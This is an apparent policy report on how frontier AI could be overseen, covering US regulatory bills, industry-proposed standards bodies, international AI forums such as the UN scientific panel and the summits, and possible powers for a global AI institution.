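FINRA works because membership is compulsory, but no developer would have to join Hassabis's body at first. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted independent audits and a clear timetable for making the system mandatory. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported his reply and complaints that FINRA itself is too gentle. A former FINRA head of enforcement said that some big brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply properly. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none, though a consultancy that advises securities lawyers counted at least 13 that seemed to qualify.

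That consultancy's clients benefit when regulators look lax, so its count should be read with some caution. Still, FINRA has thousands of member firms, none of which can threaten its budget alone. An AI body would get most of its funding from perhaps five large members, which would make it easier to pressure.

Vinh Nguyen, who signed September's open letter on evaluators, and two co-authors tried to design around this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compared companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. Their advice was to split the work from the outset, with separate structures and separate money:

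- Writing the specifications for what counts as "safe" and "tested", with no money at all from AI companies.
- Building shared testing tools, which the companies could pay for through an engineering group.
- Carrying out the evaluations.

The split makes sense because paying for a testing rig gives a company little influence over the result, while paying for the definition of "safe" may give it all the influence it needs. Neutral money would be harder to find. It would presumably have to come from Congress or charities, and critics of the AI Evaluator Forum already object to its members' ties with charities.

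Nguyen and his co-authors also noted that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every American frontier model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets. If it hands too much to the intelligence agencies, the public won't learn what it found, but without their help it may leave the most dangerous abilities untested. They also warned that allies in Europe and Asia would hesitate to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

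### Standards without a new agency

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis objected to any new federal regulator. He wrote that after the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. A president could therefore dismiss an AI regulator for blocking a friend's model, or for failing to block a critic's. Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

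Gadinis proposes that an independent board write a standard for frontier developers and that auditors check whether each developer meets it. His precedent is accounting, where the profession set up a committee in London in 1973 to write international standards. The committee operated as a club for about 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it reformed. Since 2001, members of the reformed board have worked full-time, given up their ties to accounting firms, and drawn salaries from a foundation they don't control. A group of securities regulators can veto appointments to the board but can't change its decisions. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

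The White House Accord illustrates his worry about audits without a standard to check against. The administration has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the control standards are not due until January.

The accounting precedent is weaker on enforcement. Companies follow accounting standards because securities regulators make them. Someone in government would also have to require the AI standard, and in Washington that person would answer to the president. Gadinis's design would limit that influence, since a president could stop requiring the standard but couldn't rewrite it or dismiss its writers. A good standard also doesn't guarantee honest auditors. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts.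 Congress responded the next year by creating a public board, under the SEC, to inspect auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

Three serious proposals were before Congress by early December. Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had just introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

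| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may enter a company | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators, working inside the company |
| Who may block a model | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government; no advanced model comes out without its approval | The Secretary of Commerce, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
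| Who is liable | Developers pay civil penalties for breaking the rules (July version) | No new liability rule in Hashim and colleagues' comparison | Developers, for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

An independent verification organisation is a private evaluator with a government licence. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the role of these organisations in the July version of FRONTIER, parts of which her November revision replaced. The very largest developers would each hire one, which could see unredacted records at any time. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The developer could demand a quick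 hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying the order would cost up to $10 million a day.

This procedure would have been useful in July 2026, because it covers internal use and research models as well as products. Its weakness is that the developer picks the organisation, much as Gujarat's plants used to pick their auditors. A regulator that can revoke licences would deter some leniency, but it would have to detect the leniency before it could act.

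The SAFE draft avoids that problem by sending in government staff to test models both before a company uses them internally and before release. Hashim and his colleagues judged it the strongest of the three. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing office, require limits on how fast capabilities grow and set a minimum for human oversight. In effect, the office could ban fully automated AI research. The liability rule would also give developers a reason to be careful about dangers no inspector had thought of. The draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy, who said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

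Most of SAFE would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, though its emergency powers would start almost immediately. New risks could emerge during that delay, given that no AI agents had broken into another company 18 months before December 2026.

People who want strict rules disagree about whether the government should do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the right tests don't exist yet, and that licensing private verifiers would draw money and talent into inventing them. The government's recent record supports the second view. The administration replaced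 its first choice for director of its testing office because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his replacement resigned in July after about three months. A rule against hiring anyone from a frontier developer would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei published his own outline for legislation on 30 November. He wanted a law with five elements:

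1. Requirements to assess risk.
2. Testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.
5. Pacing the frontier of AI as a whole.

The fourth and fifth go well beyond what most company heads have accepted, and SAFE is the only one of the three bills that deals with them directly. The others depend heavily on who carries them out. "Testing and auditing" could mean a government inspector with a right of entry, or a consultant the company favors.

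A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October, and it was much closer to the consultant. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that evaluators could certify themselves. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh how blocking it might harm the developer, its users and the public. The draft would have overridden the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

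The draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated research were better than those in July's FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the part on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints. The November principles may be part of that change, but they are still only headings, with no clauses written.

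### The industry as author of its own rules

Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own oversight, however sincere its leaders are. He complains that Amodei has called only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He argues that evaluators working inside Anthropic would either earn as much as its engineers, paid by people invested in the company, or earn a fraction as much and eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf prefers to start from existing law, and cites former Federal Trade Commission head Lina Khan, who has argued that the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

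The leaked draft and the extent of agreement among industry leaders are both good evidence for Karpf's argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had converged on a rough framework of outside testing and a single standards body. Outsiders should ask what the framework leaves out, because the companies that agreed on it so quickly are the ones due to be regulated.

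But a proposal that suits its author can still be right. A regulator that refused to listen to the companies would write bad tests. A better safeguard is to let developers give evidence but keep them out of the final decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups asked for this in a September letter to Senate leaders. They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set binding standards, and they wanted audits to be mandatory and independent. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard and said a law should require them everywhere.

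Karpf's point about salaries is harder to answer, and it applies to government inspectors too. A waiting period like the one for bank examiners would help, though it would also put off some good applicants.

### Large firms and the race

Others object that compulsory oversight would protect the biggest companies from competition, because a rule that costs every firm the same hurts small ones most. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, partly supports this. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep big suppliers than small ones, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of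 the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were scrutinizing most closely.

The American AI proposals, however, are narrower than the privacy law, which applied to firms of almost every size. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier. July's FRONTIER Act would require a verification organisation only for developers that had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. A $50 million verification fee would be at most half a percent of that spending, and the cost of chips keeps far more competitors out of this market than an audit would. Thresholds can still do harm if lawmakers set them badly or never update them, and a company just below one has a reason to stay there.

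Opponents also say that mandates would slow the country's progress in AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government so worried about discouraging AI development that it has opposed state rules. A 30-day review before release would make customers wait up to a month longer for each model, but researchers could work on the next one in the meantime, so the pace of improvement would hardly change. The delay would grow only if models had to queue for review, which would happen if Congress created a licensing system like MONITOR's and then didn't pay for enough staff.

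Limits on capability growth are different because they are meant to slow development. Their supporters have to argue that the extra safety is worth losing some ground to foreign competitors, or that those competitors will slow down too.

A condition on sales would at least treat foreign and American developers equally, since a Chinese company would have to pass the same tests to sell in the United States. Kahn thought that if the tests were strict enough, other countries might come to rely on them, as many already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But the condition wouldn't apply to a government that builds a powerful model for its own army or spies, because that government doesn't need American customers.

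## What have international AI bodies achieved so far?

Other governments can only persuade or pressure a state that doesn't need American customers, and they have had many forums for doing so. Since 2019, states have written AI principles, signed a treaty, held four global summits, linked their testing institutes and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations. They have agreed on some definitions and a good deal of science, and they got many companies to publish safety policies. But no international body can inspect an AI developer or punish a state that breaks its promises.

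### Principles and a shared definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental AI principles in May 2019. Its members and a few other countries promised to promote transparent, secure and accountable AI that respects human rights. The United States signed up under Trump's first administration. China isn't an OECD member and hasn't signed up, but a month later it accepted very similar principles as a member of the G20, the group of the largest economies.

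The OECD can't make anyone follow its AI principles. Its officials collect national policies and publish comparisons. Their most useful product is probably a definition of an AI system, which the EU adapted for its AI Act and the Council of Europe for its treaty. Governments need a shared definition to compare their rules or combine their counts of AI incidents.

Canada and France started the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020, with 15 founding members, to connect researchers with policymakers. The United States hesitated before joining. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology officer, presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China, which has never been a member. The partnership's experts could only study and advise, and they wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI programme.

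The G7, seven rich democracies that include the United States but not China, aimed more directly at frontier developers. Its Hiroshima process, named after the 2023 summit in Japan, produced a code of conduct with 11 actions, including testing models before release, sharing information about incidents and protecting models from theft. The Biden administration supported the code, which companies follow voluntarily. Since 2025, companies have been able to report how they follow it on a form that the OECD publishes. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, completed the first round, but nobody audits the answers.

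The G7 may be losing political interest in the process. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the form was updated in May 2026. A month later, at Évian in France, G7 leaders had lunch with executives from the main AI companies but did not mention the process in the texts they adopted.

### The one treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and offer remedies to people whose rights it violates. China has not signed the treaty, and the United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it.

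The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, which it didn't have by the end of 2025. It lets each country decide how to deal with private companies, and it exempts national security. Countries report on their own compliance to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors and can't impose penalties.

The main practical result so far is a method the Council of Europe adopted in November 2024 for assessing how an AI system might affect people's rights. An official could use it to examine a program that decides welfare claims, but it would help much less in finding out whether a new model can plan a cyberattack.

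### Four summits

Britain held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not oblige them to act, but getting both Washington and Beijing to sign it was an achievement. On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before and after release.

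At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of the EU and ten countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration on safe and innovative AI. China took part in the ministers' meeting but didn't sign the resulting statement. The summit's more important result was a set of commitments from companies.

China was among 61 signatories of the declaration from the Paris summit of February 2025, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, but the United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The British government complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. The summit did produce a new foundation for public-interest AI, which started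 with $400 million.

Eighty-seven countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), held in New Delhi in February 2026. The EU and a UN agricultural fund also endorsed it. Endorsement committed them to very little, since the word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

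At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models better in languages that developers tend to neglect (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Both promises are worthwhile but have little to do with dangerous capabilities.

At the same summit, Kratsios, by then head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In his speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he argued that AI policy must be local, and that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. He offered other countries American AI systems and help paying for them. The United States' endorsement of the declaration that week was consistent with this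 position, because the declaration required nothing of it.

Over these four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while attention to catastrophic risk shrank. Part of the growth came from later hosts inviting more countries, and poorer countries had good reasons to want a wider agenda. But a host who wants every government to sign can only include what the most reluctant one will accept.

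### What the companies promised at Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. They included the leading American developers and several Chinese companies, such as Zhipu AI, although DeepSeek never signed. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit nine months later. The framework had to define what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. If the company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

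METR counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Zhipu and France's Mistral were among the signatories that had not published one. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft, promised a final version within three months and took about six. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of the model's safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its promises.

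No host government could fine anyone over this, or even officially rule on whether Google was right. The promise to stop is the most important and the hardest to judge, because each company sets its own threshold and can change it, much as Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

Still, the commitments seem to have had some effect. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such policies before Seoul, but within a year twelve companies had. Some might have published anyway as customers and lawmakers grew more interested. California and the EU later based legal duties on the same kind of document, which was easier because companies had already shown they could write one.

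### The testing institutes

Britain and the United States both announced government AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not included. The Biden administration hosted the launch, and the United States was the network's first chair.

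The institutes do technical work together, which most of the other bodies don't. For the launch, American, British and Singaporean testers ran a joint exercise on one of Meta's Llama models to see how much differences in method affected the results. American and British testers also jointly tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release in late 2024. But the network has no right of access to models, so its members can test only those that anyone can download or that a developer chooses to show them.

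In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) emphasized the removal of "safety". Earlier that year, Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration had turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

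UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reports that the United States was still listed as a member at the time of the rebrand. A technical agenda was probably easier for Washington to accept than one with "safety" in its title. But a network devoted to measurement can help governments agree on how dangerous a model is without addressing what they should do about it.

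The members have since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice in evaluation, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes. Governments would need a document like this before they could promise each other that their developers will pass certain tests, but China would have had no part in writing it.

### The United Nations

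The UN's membership is nearly universal, so its AI bodies can include the many countries outside the G7. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory group of 39 experts, including Americans and Chinese. In September 2024, the group published *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended measures including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund to help poorer countries and a small AI office. The group considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but decided not to recommend one yet.

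The United States was cooperative at the time. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, with China as a co-sponsor, and in July it co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries. In September, governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on digital technology.

It took almost another year to settle the details. The General Assembly adopted them without a vote on 26 August 2025, in a resolution that sets narrow limits (the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025)):

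- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. They summarise existing research in a yearly report that must not prescribe policy.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together once a year for up to two days. Its two co-chairs write a summary.
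- Neither body deals with military AI.
- The UN supports both from existing resources, with voluntary donations on top.

Excluding military AI may have been necessary to reach agreement, but it leaves much of what worries Washington and Beijing about each other outside both bodies' mandates.

The Trump administration let the resolution pass and then opposed the panel and the Dialogue it created. American officials spoke out at the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China voted in favour, according to the Philippine newspaper the Inquirer. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence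 Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel nonetheless includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese, because its members don't represent their governments.

#### The panel's first report

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The members agreed that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them, and that nobody has a reliable way to keep highly autonomous systems under control. They also found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

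The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes. Most of these exist at the corporate level. Few come with any measure of whether they work, and the panel described the evidence on their real-world effectiveness as thin. It also called existing forums, including the summits and the institute network, "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and named a UN platform as one promising option for a more continuous discussion. The UN created the panel, so it might be expected to favour a UN platform, but its description of the other forums is fair.

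The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues still criticised the report in Tech Policy Press for not establishing the panel's independence. Britain's delegate had anticipated this kind of complaint in February, when he urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

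#### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a senior adviser, Katie Strickland, who talked about adoption and economic growth. China's ambassador spoke about narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries.

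Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues noticed that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. This matters for proposals that the UN regulate frontier developers, because many of the governments that vote there mainly want access to the technology. That is a reasonable aim, and a global body that ignored it would struggle to attract members.

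The result was the co-chairs' summary, which records four areas of emerging agreement. The UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them: AI has great promise as well as risks, divides between countries persist, human rights and children need protection, and no government or company can govern AI alone. Probably no government would object to any of these.

In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed more than the Geneva meeting achieved. Its six proposed outcomes included a global framework for evaluating frontier models, and it warned against two days of scripted national statements. The plan allowed two annual meetings to produce these outcomes, so it can't be judged a failure after one. The second meeting, in New York in May 2027, is supposed to go a little further. Its co-chairs must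 consult governments and try to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The General Assembly will then decide whether to continue either body.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley commissioned a separate scientific review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Bengio also chairs this review, so people easily confuse it with the UN panel's work. The review has no connection to the General Assembly, covers fewer countries and concentrates on the risks of advanced models, whereas the panel also considers subjects such as education, jobs and culture.

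The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the second full edition, came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. More than 100 experts contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the writers had the final say over the text. China took part. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

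The arrangement has an advantage over a UN negotiation because no government can weaken wording it dislikes, but its weakness is that governments don't have to accept the text.

### Where the record falls short

| Body | China | United States | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | Accepted the G20 version | Member | Publishing comparisons of national policies |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Not a member | Member | Publishing companies' own answers |
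| Council of Europe convention | Has not signed | Signed, not ratified | Legal duties that states report on themselves |
| AI summits | Signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi | Seeking declarations and pledges |
| Institute network | Not a member | Member | Testing models that developers make available |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Voted for the panel | Voted against the panel | Reports and a yearly meeting |
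| International AI Safety Report | Took part | Backed the first edition only | Reports |

The bodies that do technical work on models do not include China, and the United States does not support the ones with the widest membership. China has also started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no Western members so far.

In 2024, the UN's advisory group looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the seven G7 members belonged to all of them, and 118 countries belonged to none. The New Delhi summit and the Geneva meeting have since included many of those 118 countries, though mostly for discussion.

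After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided which outsiders could investigate and what they could examine. No international body had the right to send investigators, or to demand the logs on behalf of other countries whose computers might have been attacked next.

### Do shared facts and contacts help?

Supporters of these bodies would say that the reports and meetings are groundwork, and that it is too early to judge the bodies by whether they carry out inspections. They would argue that governments can't write a treaty on dangerous models until they agree on what one looks like, and that officials who have never met will find it hard to manage a crisis together.

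There is some evidence for this. Tanner and colleagues summarised a private discussion among AI policy specialists in July 2026. Participants saw growing agreement across forums about the main risks, partly because of the two scientific reports. They also said that the International AI Safety Report's categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law. If so, officials in Beijing and experts in Montreal at least classify the risks in the same way. However, the remarks are anonymous and second-hand, and the Chinese categories might have come from elsewhere. The joint tests by American and British officials are firmer evidence that contacts can lead to useful work, but those two governments were already close allies.

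The strongest evidence against the argument is that the United States went from leading UN resolutions on AI to voting against the UN's experts between 2023 and 2026, even as the science became clearer and the meetings more frequent. A change of president explains that better than any lack of information. The New Delhi summit was similarly discouraging. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed dangers such as loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of this reached the official outcome. The delegates had the shared facts and the contacts, and their governments still preferred a text about access and growth.

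These bodies probably make an agreement easier to write once governments want one, but there is little sign that they make governments want one. The panel and the Dialogue cost very little compared with what AI companies spend, and anything like them would be hard to set up during an emergency. The risk is that governments will point to a summit as proof that they are dealing with the problem.

### The Manchester Compact

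Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants to use it for a more substantial agreement. In September 2026, its prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented Britain as an honest broker between the powers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the proposed agreement a name, the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

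1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham was worried about recursive self-improvement. In a letter published the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

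Under the third guardrail, states would promise one another that AI companies will have watchdogs. It does not settle any of the details that determine whether a watchdog is effective, including who appoints the experts and what they may see. The standards might supply some of those details, and few governments could write them better, because the institute has been testing frontier models since 2023. Burnham has also offered the institute's help to other countries, which would give them a reason other than diplomacy to take part.

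The G20 is a sensible place to try. The United States, China, India, Russia and the EU all belong, and with 21 members it is much smaller than the UN. But it has no permanent staff or enforcement powers, and it normally works by consensus. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration without it. They could adopt the Compact without it too, but an agreement on frontier AI would be close to useless without the country that has most of the leading developers.

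Burnham will have to persuade an American administration that explicitly rejects global governance of AI. He might get further by presenting the Compact as a set of national promises, with each country checking its own compliance, since Washington has already encouraged outside audits of its developers through the White House Accord. That would be easier for China to accept too, though each country would have to trust the other's checks.

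Britain's lack of its own AI legislation weakens its case. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the country will seek an international agreement before it legislates, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Burnham would therefore be asking other countries to guarantee independent checks that British law doesn't require of London-based Google DeepMind. A domestic law would take time and cover few frontier developers, but it would give other governments something to copy. Even so, if Washington and Beijing both accepted the third guardrail, they would be going further than they did in the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, the two summit texts that both have signed.

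## What powers could a global AI body have?

The existing bodies can publish, advise and convene meetings. A new one could do much more. Researchers' proposals range from a panel of scientists to an authority that could forbid a company to train a model. In 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted 49 such proposals into seven models in LawAI's *International AI Institutions*. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible bodies. The team behind it included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies a global body would oversee.

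### From advice to prohibition

The main powers, from weakest to strongest, are these:

1. Pooling science. Ho and colleagues suggested a commission to assess risks, much as the UN's climate panel does, and a joint project to give safety researchers computing power and access to advanced models. The UN's scientific panel now does part of the commission's job.
2. Setting standards for matters such as testing, security and incident reports. Each state decides whether to adopt them. International standards usually take years to write, which is a serious handicap when models change every few months.
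3. Auditing national regulators. The body checks whether a state has adequate rules and enforces them, but leaves the companies to the state.
4. Inspecting sites. The body's own staff enter data centres or developers' offices. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recalls.
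5. Licensing or limiting development. The body decides which models anyone may build or use. One proposal in LawAI's review, from the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury, would let a global body halt the use of a model altogether, with AI companies paying for it unconditionally.

Governments give up more sovereignty and more secrets with each step. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder as monitoring became more intrusive. Even standards can be hard to agree on if they touch on values. LawAI cites research by von Ingersleben, who found that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards, but governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones.

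Several prominent people called for strong AI governance in September 2026. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, wanted governments to draw on their experience with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases (Robinson and Üzümcü, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, 2026). A candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons, according to *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (Digital Journal, 2026).

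The nuclear comparison is hard to turn into a design. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), anyone proposing an AI inspectorate has to settle what inspectors would vouch for, what would trigger a closer look, and how the response would escalate. The strongest proposals also depend on chip-monitoring methods that aren't yet reliable enough for governments, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

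### Certifying states instead of companies

The middle option is for the global body to audit national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes this option in detail. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states, which would license and supervise their own developers. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those states. The proposal does not cover military AI.

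The proposal doesn't set a timetable, so this example of how the process might work borrows some details from aviation and banking. Suppose a country with two frontier developers joins and passes the required licensing law.

1. Auditors visit its regulator. The law is fine, but the regulator has nine staff and has licensed every model on the developer's word.
2. The organisation gives the government a year to fix this and offers help. Kyrgyzstan got such help after an aviation audit in 2016, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States came to train its officials.
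3. The government is proud of its developers and hires only three more people. When the year is up, the organisation withdraws the country's certification and publishes its reasons.
4. Trade bans in the other members' laws take effect. Their businesses can't buy the country's AI products, and their chipmakers can't supply its data centres.
5. The two developers lose most of their foreign customers. They press the government to give in, or move to a certified country.
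6. The government pays for a proper regulator, and a new audit restores the certificate.

Punishing a rule-breaker usually takes political will, and each country would rather leave it to the others. Trager and colleagues propose making the trade bans a condition of certification, so a member that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change its own law and risk losing its certificate. They admit the arrangement could break down if a very large market left.

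### How aviation and banking apply the pressure

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits states' safety oversight, but the power to ground airlines belongs to its members. In 2015, ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon blocked new Thai flights, and in June ICAO published a formal safety warning. The American regulator, the FAA, runs its own assessments of other countries and downgraded Thailand that December, which stopped Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and recertified its airlines. ICAO lifted the warning in 2017, but the FAA didn't restore the rating until 2025.

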